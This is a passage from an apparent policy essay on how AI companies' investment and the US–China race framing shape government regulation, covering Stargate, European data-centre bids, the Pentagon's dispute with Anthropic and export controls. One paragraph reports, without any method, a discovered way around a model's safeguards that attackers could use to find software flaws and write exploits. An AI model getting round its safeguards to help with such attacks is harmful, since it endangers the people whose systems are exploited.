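As the theory of structural power predicts, an official here names what the country stands to lose. But Sacks was an investor who already favoured light regulation, and he might have opposed strict rules just as firmly if AI had contributed nothing to growth. The evidence also does not fully support his recession warning. Josh Bivens, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, calculates that a $10 trillion fall in share values would cut consumer spending by about $200 billion, or 0.65 per cent of GDP. He thinks this would probably not push an otherwise healthy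 economy into recession. A simultaneous fall in data-centre investment would make the damage worse. The institute's *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy* estimates that AI investment and consumer spending driven by share prices together account for more than a percentage point of growth.

Trade policy is better evidence of dependence than Sacks's remarks, because the administration has made an exception to a policy it otherwise favours. Trump has imposed tariffs on a wide range of imports but largely spared AI hardware, even though AI-related products made up 23 per cent of American imports in 2025. Lobbying may have helped to secure the exemption. The exemption is also incomplete. A 15 per cent tariff on polysilicon products is due on 4 December 2026, which led companies to import equipment early.

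In the decision rule, AI's contribution to growth raises G (what the country could lose) but not p (how much a particular regulation increases the chance of losing it). Requiring developers to publish their safety tests would hardly stop most data-centre projects, however important those projects are to the economy. Opponents of regulation therefore have to argue that p is high as well, and in doing so they use instrumental power that relies on structural power. In August 2026, for example, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya warned that too many restrictions could drive capital abroad and that American investment could "go off of a cliff" (Benzinga, *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'*, 2026).

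### The fall in AI shares

Investors also see politics as a threat to the build-out. On 5 November 2026, two days after the US midterm elections, the Nasdaq Composite, a share index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5 per cent. *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, 2026) reported that investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' victory would slow data-centre construction. Politics cannot explain the whole decline, because chip shares had already fallen more than 10 per cent in October.

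A loss of business confidence should make officials more cautious, but it can also weaken the firms. A company that struggles to raise money has less new investment to offer a government, and its promises are less believable.

### What Stargate promised and what it got

Trump announced Stargate at the White House on 21 January 2025, the day after his inauguration. He stood beside Sam Altman of OpenAI, Larry Ellison of the software company Oracle and Masayoshi Son of SoftBank, a Japanese investment group. The companies promised to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately.

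The $500 billion was a target, and the companies still had to raise most of it. By May 2025 the developers of the first site, in Abilene, Texas, had secured about $15 billion in debt and equity. In September OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank named five more American sites and said they had plans for more than $400 billion of investment over three years. Only part of the Abilene site was running at that point. By April 2026 OpenAI was reining in its spending plans before a stock-market listing, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). But a politician can take credit for the full $500 billion on the day it is announced, and doing so gives the government a reason to keep the project alive.

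The federal government mainly offered land, faster permits and tax relief. At the announcement, Trump said he would use emergency declarations to help the companies get electricity. In July 2025 he ordered agencies to speed up environmental reviews for large data centres and open federal land to them. *Our governments have sold AI out to Big Tech* (Ebert, 2025) counts more than a dozen federal sites designated for data centres. A tax law passed the same month as the order let companies deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year they buy it. The deduction is valuable to anyone buying chips, but it also applies to other industries.

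This policy predates Stargate. President Joe Biden had signed his own order to lease federal land for AI data centres a week before the announcement. Biden and Trump disagreed about most things, including AI regulation, but offered the industry similar help with land and power. This suggests that the help came more from the government's dependence on the investment than from the companies' ties to Trump, although both presidents also wanted to stay ahead of China.

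On 20 January, the day before he announced Stargate, Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. He had promised the repeal during his campaign, so Stargate is unlikely to have caused it, though it may have given him another reason to keep regulation light.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argues that these firms tie their futures to a national strategy of dominance and government investment. On this view, the firms help make the government dependent on them. Stargate is a good example because its founders chose to present a private investment plan as a national project, with the president as its host.

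### Britain and France compete for projects

In July 2025 OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with the British government meant to promote economic growth (OpenAI, 2025). Two months later, during Trump's state visit, it announced Stargate UK with the chipmaker Nvidia and Nscale, a British data-centre company. The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026) describes a plan to install 8,000 AI chips in north-east England, with room to grow to 31,000. According to *OpenAI pauses UK data centre deal over energy costs and regulation* (2026), OpenAI had said the project would strengthen Britain's "sovereign compute capabilities".

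OpenAI paused Stargate UK on 9 April 2026. It said it would go ahead when "the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed, but gave no date. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI 'pauses' Stargate UK* says the regulatory complaint was mainly about copyright and suggests that wider uncertainties also played a part.

There is good reason for that suspicion, because OpenAI was cutting costs at the time and seems to have done little to prepare for the project. *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company had apparently not inspected a key site before announcing the project. Even if the government had changed its copyright law to win OpenAI back, the company might still not have wanted to build.

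British policy had changed most on energy. In November 2025, before the pause, the government promised cheaper electricity from 2027 for data centres in some of its "AI growth zones", including the one in the north-east. On copyright, it had proposed in December 2024 that developers could train on protected works unless the owners opted out, but the data law that Parliament passed in June 2025 contained no such exception. The Labour Party had promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for developers of the most powerful models, but had not introduced a bill by the time OpenAI announced Stargate UK. Fear of losing investment may have contributed to that delay, but this project came too late to explain it.

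Another British project ran into trouble because of a delayed grid connection. In October 2026 Microsoft withdrew from a £2 billion Nscale data centre in Loughton, near London, where it would have been the main tenant (DCD, *Microsoft pulls out of delayed Nscale data center in Loughton, Essex*). The site's connection had slipped to the 2030s (Ingham, 2026, *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre*), a delay that looser AI rules would not have shortened.

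France attracted much larger promises. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment, including €30 billion to €50 billion from the United Arab Emirates for a single campus and €20 billion from the Canadian investor Brookfield. Investors could spread the promised money over many years. The backers of the Emirati campus, who include Mistral, did not plan to start construction until the second half of 2026 or to open the campus before 2028.

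In return, France offered plentiful nuclear power and 35 sites ready for development. The government had also proposed a bill that would let the state classify very large data centres as projects of major national interest, which would allow it to issue the building permits itself and adapt local planning documents. The bill went to parliament in April 2024, ten months before the summit, so the Paris pledges cannot have prompted it, though they may have made it harder to drop.

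None of this changed AI safety rules, which in France come mainly from the EU AI Act. France also sought to delay the Act's high-risk rules, but that was a separate matter because those rules apply to any AI system sold in the EU, wherever its data centre is. France attracted €109 billion in pledges despite the Act, while progress on Stargate UK slowed even though Britain had no comparable law. Two countries are too few to settle the question, but the comparison suggests that investors choosing a site care more about electricity and land than about AI safety law.

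Being able to build data centres abroad gives a firm more influence over local terms than over a safety law that covers every model sold in the country, because the firm cannot escape such a law by moving its computers. Copyright is more closely tied to location, because developers copy protected works where they train their models. OpenAI's complaint about British copyright would therefore make more sense for a data centre that trains models than for one that mainly runs finished ones.

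### The obsolescing bargain

*Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon's book about multinational companies, describes how such bargaining changes over time. Before a foreign company opens a mine, it can compare countries, and a government that wants the investment has to offer good terms. Once the mine is built, the company can't move it. The government can then raise taxes or tighten the rules, and the company will usually stay as long as the mine covers its running costs. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain. Companies that expect it ask for guarantees before they build.

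A data centre is like a mine in that its buildings and grid connection cannot be moved. The wait at Loughton shows how valuable a working connection can be. But a data centre's chips soon fall behind newer ones. *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account* (2026), another Federal Reserve note, finds that companies benefit from the rapid progress in equipment only if they keep investing in each new generation.

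Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion, with $4 billion for buildings and power that last 25 years and $6 billion for chips that last five. If prices stay the same, the owner would need to spend another $24 billion on four more sets of chips to keep the site running for 25 years. On opening day, about 70 per cent of the site's $34 billion lifetime investment is therefore still undecided. The owner of a mine has usually spent most of the money by the time it opens. The host government can impose harsher terms on the data centre between chip purchases, but it risks losing the next one.

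The prospect of expansion also gives a firm leverage. Stargate UK might have grown from 8,000 chips to 31,000, so the British government would still have had something to lose after the first phase opened. Vernon's bargain therefore applies only in part, because a firm's leverage falls after construction but recovers each time the firm has to decide on new equipment.

Scarce electricity strengthens a host country's position against an AI firm that might leave. If the firm gives up a data centre with a working power supply, another operator may be glad to take it over, and the departing firm would have to wait for a power connection somewhere else.

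### Local opposition and the midterms

Data centres offer local politicians few permanent jobs in return for the land and electricity they use. The American Edge Project, a pro-technology advocacy group, expects nearly 2,800 data centres in the United States to create almost 700,000 permanent jobs. Even that estimate averages about 250 jobs per data centre, whereas Tesla planned to start its factory in Brandenburg with 12,000 workers. Researchers at the Brookings Institution find that the local economic benefits of a large data centre shrink considerably once construction ends.

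Residents have often fought projects successfully. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local opposition, counted $64 billion of American projects that opponents had helped to block or delay between May 2024 and March 2025. In October 2026 a state senator in Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres, proposed a three-year moratorium on new ones. A developer has no structural power over a town that does not want its project, because the town has no reason to fear losing it.

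Electricity prices brought the issue into elections. In November 2025 Democrats won two seats on the commission that regulates electricity in Georgia after campaigning against rising bills. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says It Will Pay for Energy Upgrades at Stargate Sites* (2026) reports that in January 2026 OpenAI promised to pay for the power infrastructure its Stargate sites need. Microsoft had already made a similar commitment. Public concern about household bills thus led companies to make concessions, even though Washington was eager to keep their spending.

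Data centres' contribution to the Democrats' victory in the November 2026 midterms is less clear. Investors expected the result to slow construction, but voters had other reasons to punish the governing party, including sharply rising fuel prices and inflation of 3.6 per cent in September. The industry can also respond to complaints about bills by paying more for electricity, a concession that leaves the rules for AI models unchanged.

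## How rivalry with China shields AI firms, and when governments overrule them

American officials fear losing investment, and many also want to keep the country's lead over China in AI. The race framing, the argument that domestic AI rules would hand the lead to a rival country, makes this wish a reason to leave AI companies alone. A company can benefit even if it can't leave the country or doesn't intend to, because officials worry that rules will slow it down. Reis (2025) argues more generally in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* that governments have an incentive to remove any barrier that might weaken their power abroad. They therefore tend to rely on strong companies instead of constraining them.

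### Three premises

The race framing depends on three premises: rules slow the home champion, a slower champion lets the rival gain, and the rival's gain does more harm than the rules would prevent. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, tests similar premises. Abiri asks whether deregulation would make countries safer, without disputing that they are racing.

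The decision rule can express all three premises. Let d be the number of months by which a regulation delays the champion, s the share of that delay that turns into a smaller lead, v the value officials place on a month of lead, and B the benefit of the regulation, as before. The government drops the regulation when

d × s × v > B

Suppose B is 1 and s is 0.5. A testing requirement that delays the champion by half a month shortens its lead by a quarter of a month, so officials should drop the requirement only if they value a month of lead at more than 4. A licensing system that delays the champion by six months shortens its lead by three months, and the threshold falls to about 0.33.

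Defenders of the race framing usually treat d as large. Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a 2025 hearing on "Winning the AI Race", said the United States should out-innovate China and "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". In January 2025 Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, argued that Biden had hamstrung American companies with his AI order without considering whether China would impose similar rules on Chinese ones, which Sacks thought it obviously would not.

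China already had binding rules. Since 2023 it has required security assessments before companies offer generative AI to the public, and Baidu had to hold back its chatbot for about six months. The rules undermine Sacks's claim about China, but Baidu's delay supports the premise that rules can slow a champion. Most leading Chinese models later passed the assessments within weeks, once the paperwork was standard.

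Abiri also argues that good rules can speed companies up, but the evidence for this is weaker. IBM reported that common standards for documenting data cut its clearance time for outside data by 58 per cent, but it was measuring its own programme. Financial start-ups that completed a British regulator's testing scheme attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, but stronger firms may have been more likely to complete it. Abiri concedes that badly designed rules are costly, citing an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the financial crisis, raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. The first premise therefore holds only for some rules.

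The second premise depends on how quickly a rival can catch up. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year. Such tests can exaggerate convergence, because two models that both score near full marks cannot differ by much.

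A newer estimate, from Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), is that on 3 December 2026 the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The comparison leaves out models that companies have not released.

Both supporters and opponents of deregulation can cite a gap this small. Sacks argued that the race is close enough to justify deregulation, since a six-month delay could let a rival three months behind take the lead. Abiri concludes that deregulation cannot produce a lasting lead. Researchers change jobs, companies publish many of their models and methods spread, so a follower learns from the leader. If Chinese developers learn partly from American models, slower American progress will slow them too, and s is well below 1. The United States also has about ten times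 as much AI computing infrastructure as China. Since that advantage yields a lead of only a few months, a requirement to document safety tests is unlikely to decide who is ahead.

The third premise, about the value of a lead, is the most disputed. Abiri traces the strongest case for it to a 2018 report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which argued that early leaders gain compounding advantages that others cannot overcome. If AI speeds up AI research, a head start of a few months could grow until no rival can catch up. Abiri replies that past leads have lasted only months, and that dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, soon reach adversaries anyway.

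A future lead could be decisive even if no past lead was. But a system powerful enough to give its owner a decisive lead would also do the most harm if its developer lost control of it. Anyone who sets v very high because a lead might be decisive should therefore raise B too.

Abiri's argument also has a weakness. If capabilities spread within months, American safeguards against misuse may protect people only until a comparable Chinese model without those safeguards appears. Rules to prevent accidents with American systems would still be useful.

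### The race framing in Washington

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, when Democrats controlled the Senate. Leach grouped passages from 15 hours of testimony by 21 witnesses into themes. Company representatives voiced three ideas that senators took up: AI will bring enormous benefits, its development is inevitable, and American AI companies serve the nation's interests and values. Leach calls the last idea "AI nationalism".

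For example, William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, urged senators to balance concerns about security and abuse against "preserving the U.S. lead". Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the values of the Chinese Communist Party. Leach concludes that senators adopted this thinking after the industry had laid it out, but these examples do not establish that order, because Coons spoke at the first hearing and Dally testified at the third. Leach also relies on representative quotations, which can show that both groups talked this way but not how often.

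Companies made the argument more directly in March 2025, when the White House asked for advice on its AI strategy. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". It argued that state AI laws could harm American competitiveness and national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google asked for a federal law or policy that would override state laws, known as pre-emption. Anthropic also supported American dominance in AI, but wanted federal agencies to be able to assess powerful models quickly.

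These submissions closely resemble official statements. Trump's order of January 2025 set the goal to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and Google quoted the phrase with approval two months later. But companies had cited rivalry with China long before the order. When Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, prepared for a Senate hearing in 2018, his notes included the argument that breaking up the company would strengthen Chinese rivals.

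Similar wording does not show whether companies persuaded officials or officials persuaded companies. A company that wants looser rules will choose arguments that officials already accept, and officials who dislike regulation will welcome a security reason to avoid it. Companies also change their positions. In 2023 Anthropic's Dario Amodei told senators that a pause in American development would hand power to adversaries, but by September 2026 he was urging AI companies to slow down.

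The race framing faced a harder test when Congress considered pre-empting state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on those laws. Supporters warned that without it the country would lose the race to China. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill. The margin overstates the opposition, because even Cruz, the moratorium's leading advocate, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. Still, the fear of losing to China did not outweigh the objections of state officials from both parties.

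Trump then tried to bypass Congress. In December 2025 he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal broadband money from states with burdensome ones. But an executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals on frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by December 2026, none of which would override stronger state laws.

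### Agencies that run on the firms' systems

Governments also depend on technology companies whose services they buy. *Infrastructural Capture* (Späth and Molinero Junior, 2025), a paper from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, describes how this dependence can reinforce itself. An agency that hands a complex task to a company comes to depend on it, which gives the company political leverage. The company can use that leverage to win the next contract and deepen the dependence.

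The US government relies on AI firms for cloud computing. In 2013 the CIA signed a $600 million contract with Amazon to serve all the US intelligence agencies. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a later Pentagon contract worth up to $9 billion through 2028. Once an agency has built its systems around one provider, moving them is slow, expensive and risky.

Späth and Molinero Junior expect AI to make agencies more dependent on their suppliers than cloud storage does. An agency that changes models has to retrain staff, rebuild data pipelines and check the new model's outputs. It may also have come to rely on the old model's way of sorting information. Some companies offer their models to agencies cheaply or free so that the agencies will depend on them later.

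Officials in this position fear losing a service they use every day, a more immediate loss than falling behind China. But the companies also depend on the government. In 2025 Trump threatened to withdraw public money from Elon Musk's companies, and Musk threatened to retire the spacecraft that carries NASA's astronauts. Their quarrel was about a budget bill, so it is weak evidence that agencies' dependence softens AI rules.

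A government that uses several suppliers limits the leverage of each one, because it may be able to do without any one company even if it cannot do without all of them. Späth and Molinero Junior object that this merely spreads the dependence among private companies, and the government does still depend on the industry as a whole.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A dispute in 2026 tested whether an AI company could use this dependence to resist the government. Anthropic's contracts prohibited using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the court's opinion, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded on 24 February that the company accept "all lawful uses" within three days. Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth declared the use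 of Claude in the department's systems a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

Officials thought that replacing Claude could take up to six months, which confirms that switching was hard, but they excluded Anthropic anyway. When an appeals court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one on 25 September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing tasks the department considered necessary. Anthropic disagreed with the ruling (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The government's fear of depending on Anthropic led it to remove the company, whereas the loop that Späth and Molinero Junior describe would have led it to defer.

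The legal dispute is not over. A California judge had ruled in August that a parallel designation under a different law was "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. That ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude but not to punish Anthropic for its refusal, according to Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear the case it had lost there. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree.

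The dispute shows that the US government can act against a leading AI company even while competing with China, but not that it will restrain such a company for safety. The Pentagon wanted fewer limits on military use, and Anthropic was defending those limits.

### Restraints for safety and for national aims

The claim that governments protect their champions from regulation has to be tested against cases in which a government restrained a champion to make its technology safer, because a government may direct a champion towards national goals and still regulate it lightly. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) makes the related point that states strengthen AI companies in some ways and weaken them in others, for example by subsidising developers while restricting their exports.

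Export controls on advanced chips belong to the second kind of restraint. They are meant to deny China computing power, and in May 2025 Nvidia expected new restrictions to cost it $8 billion in sales in a single quarter. The race framing does not protect a company when its customers are Chinese. Abiri cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies that found no evidence that the controls had hindered innovation at the affected firms, which suggests that a government can impose large costs on its champions without slowing their innovation much.

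The cut-off of Anthropic's strongest models in June 2026 is harder to classify. On 12 June the Commerce Department required the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans quickly enough, so it switched the models off for everyone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes reports that another American company had alerted officials to a way around the models' safeguards. Attackers could have used this workaround to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

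The department exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos restriction on 26 June and ended the order on 30 June, 18 days after issuing it. By then Anthropic had added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Fable 5 became widely available again, but Newsday reports that only government-approved American organisations regained access to Mythos 5.

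This is the best evidence that Washington will restrain a champion for safety. The government took two of the country's most capable models off the market despite the race with China, and Anthropic strengthened its safeguards before they returned. The department stretched its legal powers to remove them. According to Mayer Brown, the department had long held that using cloud software remotely does not count as an export.

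Yet the order applied only to foreigners, although American criminals could have exploited the same weakness. One of its legal grounds was the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would obtain the models. Rivalry with China, usually an argument against regulation, was here a reason to restrict a company. The case is therefore only partial evidence against the thesis.

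The government has not turned this emergency measure into a general rule. It also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, as Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. But its pre-release checks on new models are voluntary, and private companies still decide what to build, how fast and with which safeguards, as Chesterman (2026) points out in *Architecture Without an Architect?* Chesterman also regards chip controls as proof that states remain powerful. Both observations fit a government that intervenes forcefully in an emergency but leaves routine decisions to the companies.

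The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has opened an inquiry that is closer to ordinary safety regulation. It has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI and reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The commission later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic has said the inquiry could force it to change how it designs its models, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The inquiry alone does not require that change, but it shows that rivalry with China has not put the companies beyond an existing regulator's reach.

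The proposals in Congress go further. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow, which contradicts the race framing. Passage of such a law would be strong evidence against the thesis, but as of 4 December 2026, Congress had passed none of them.

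### China and its own champions

Chinese officials face a similar choice. The legal scholar Angela Zhang, whose work Abiri cites, argues that Beijing regulates AI leniently and that this may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. In 2023, for example, regulators dropped a requirement for companies to obtain a licence before launching any generative AI service, but kept the security assessments and strict rules on political content.

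Beijing has been much harsher with its champions in the past. It halted the stock-market listing of the payments company Ant Group in 2020 and fined the online retailer Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan the following year. Zhang argues that the crackdown on internet platforms also pushed large technology companies towards fields such as AI and driverless cars. If so, the crackdown resembled American chip controls more than safety regulation, because the state was steering its champions towards national goals. The same goals may later have led it to be lenient with AI.

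China may now be changing course. On 3 November 2026 its economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). Binding rules that slowed Chinese developers would weaken the case made in Washington against regulation, since an American company could then slow down without losing as much of its lead. But this would happen only if American officials believed Beijing was enforcing the rules.
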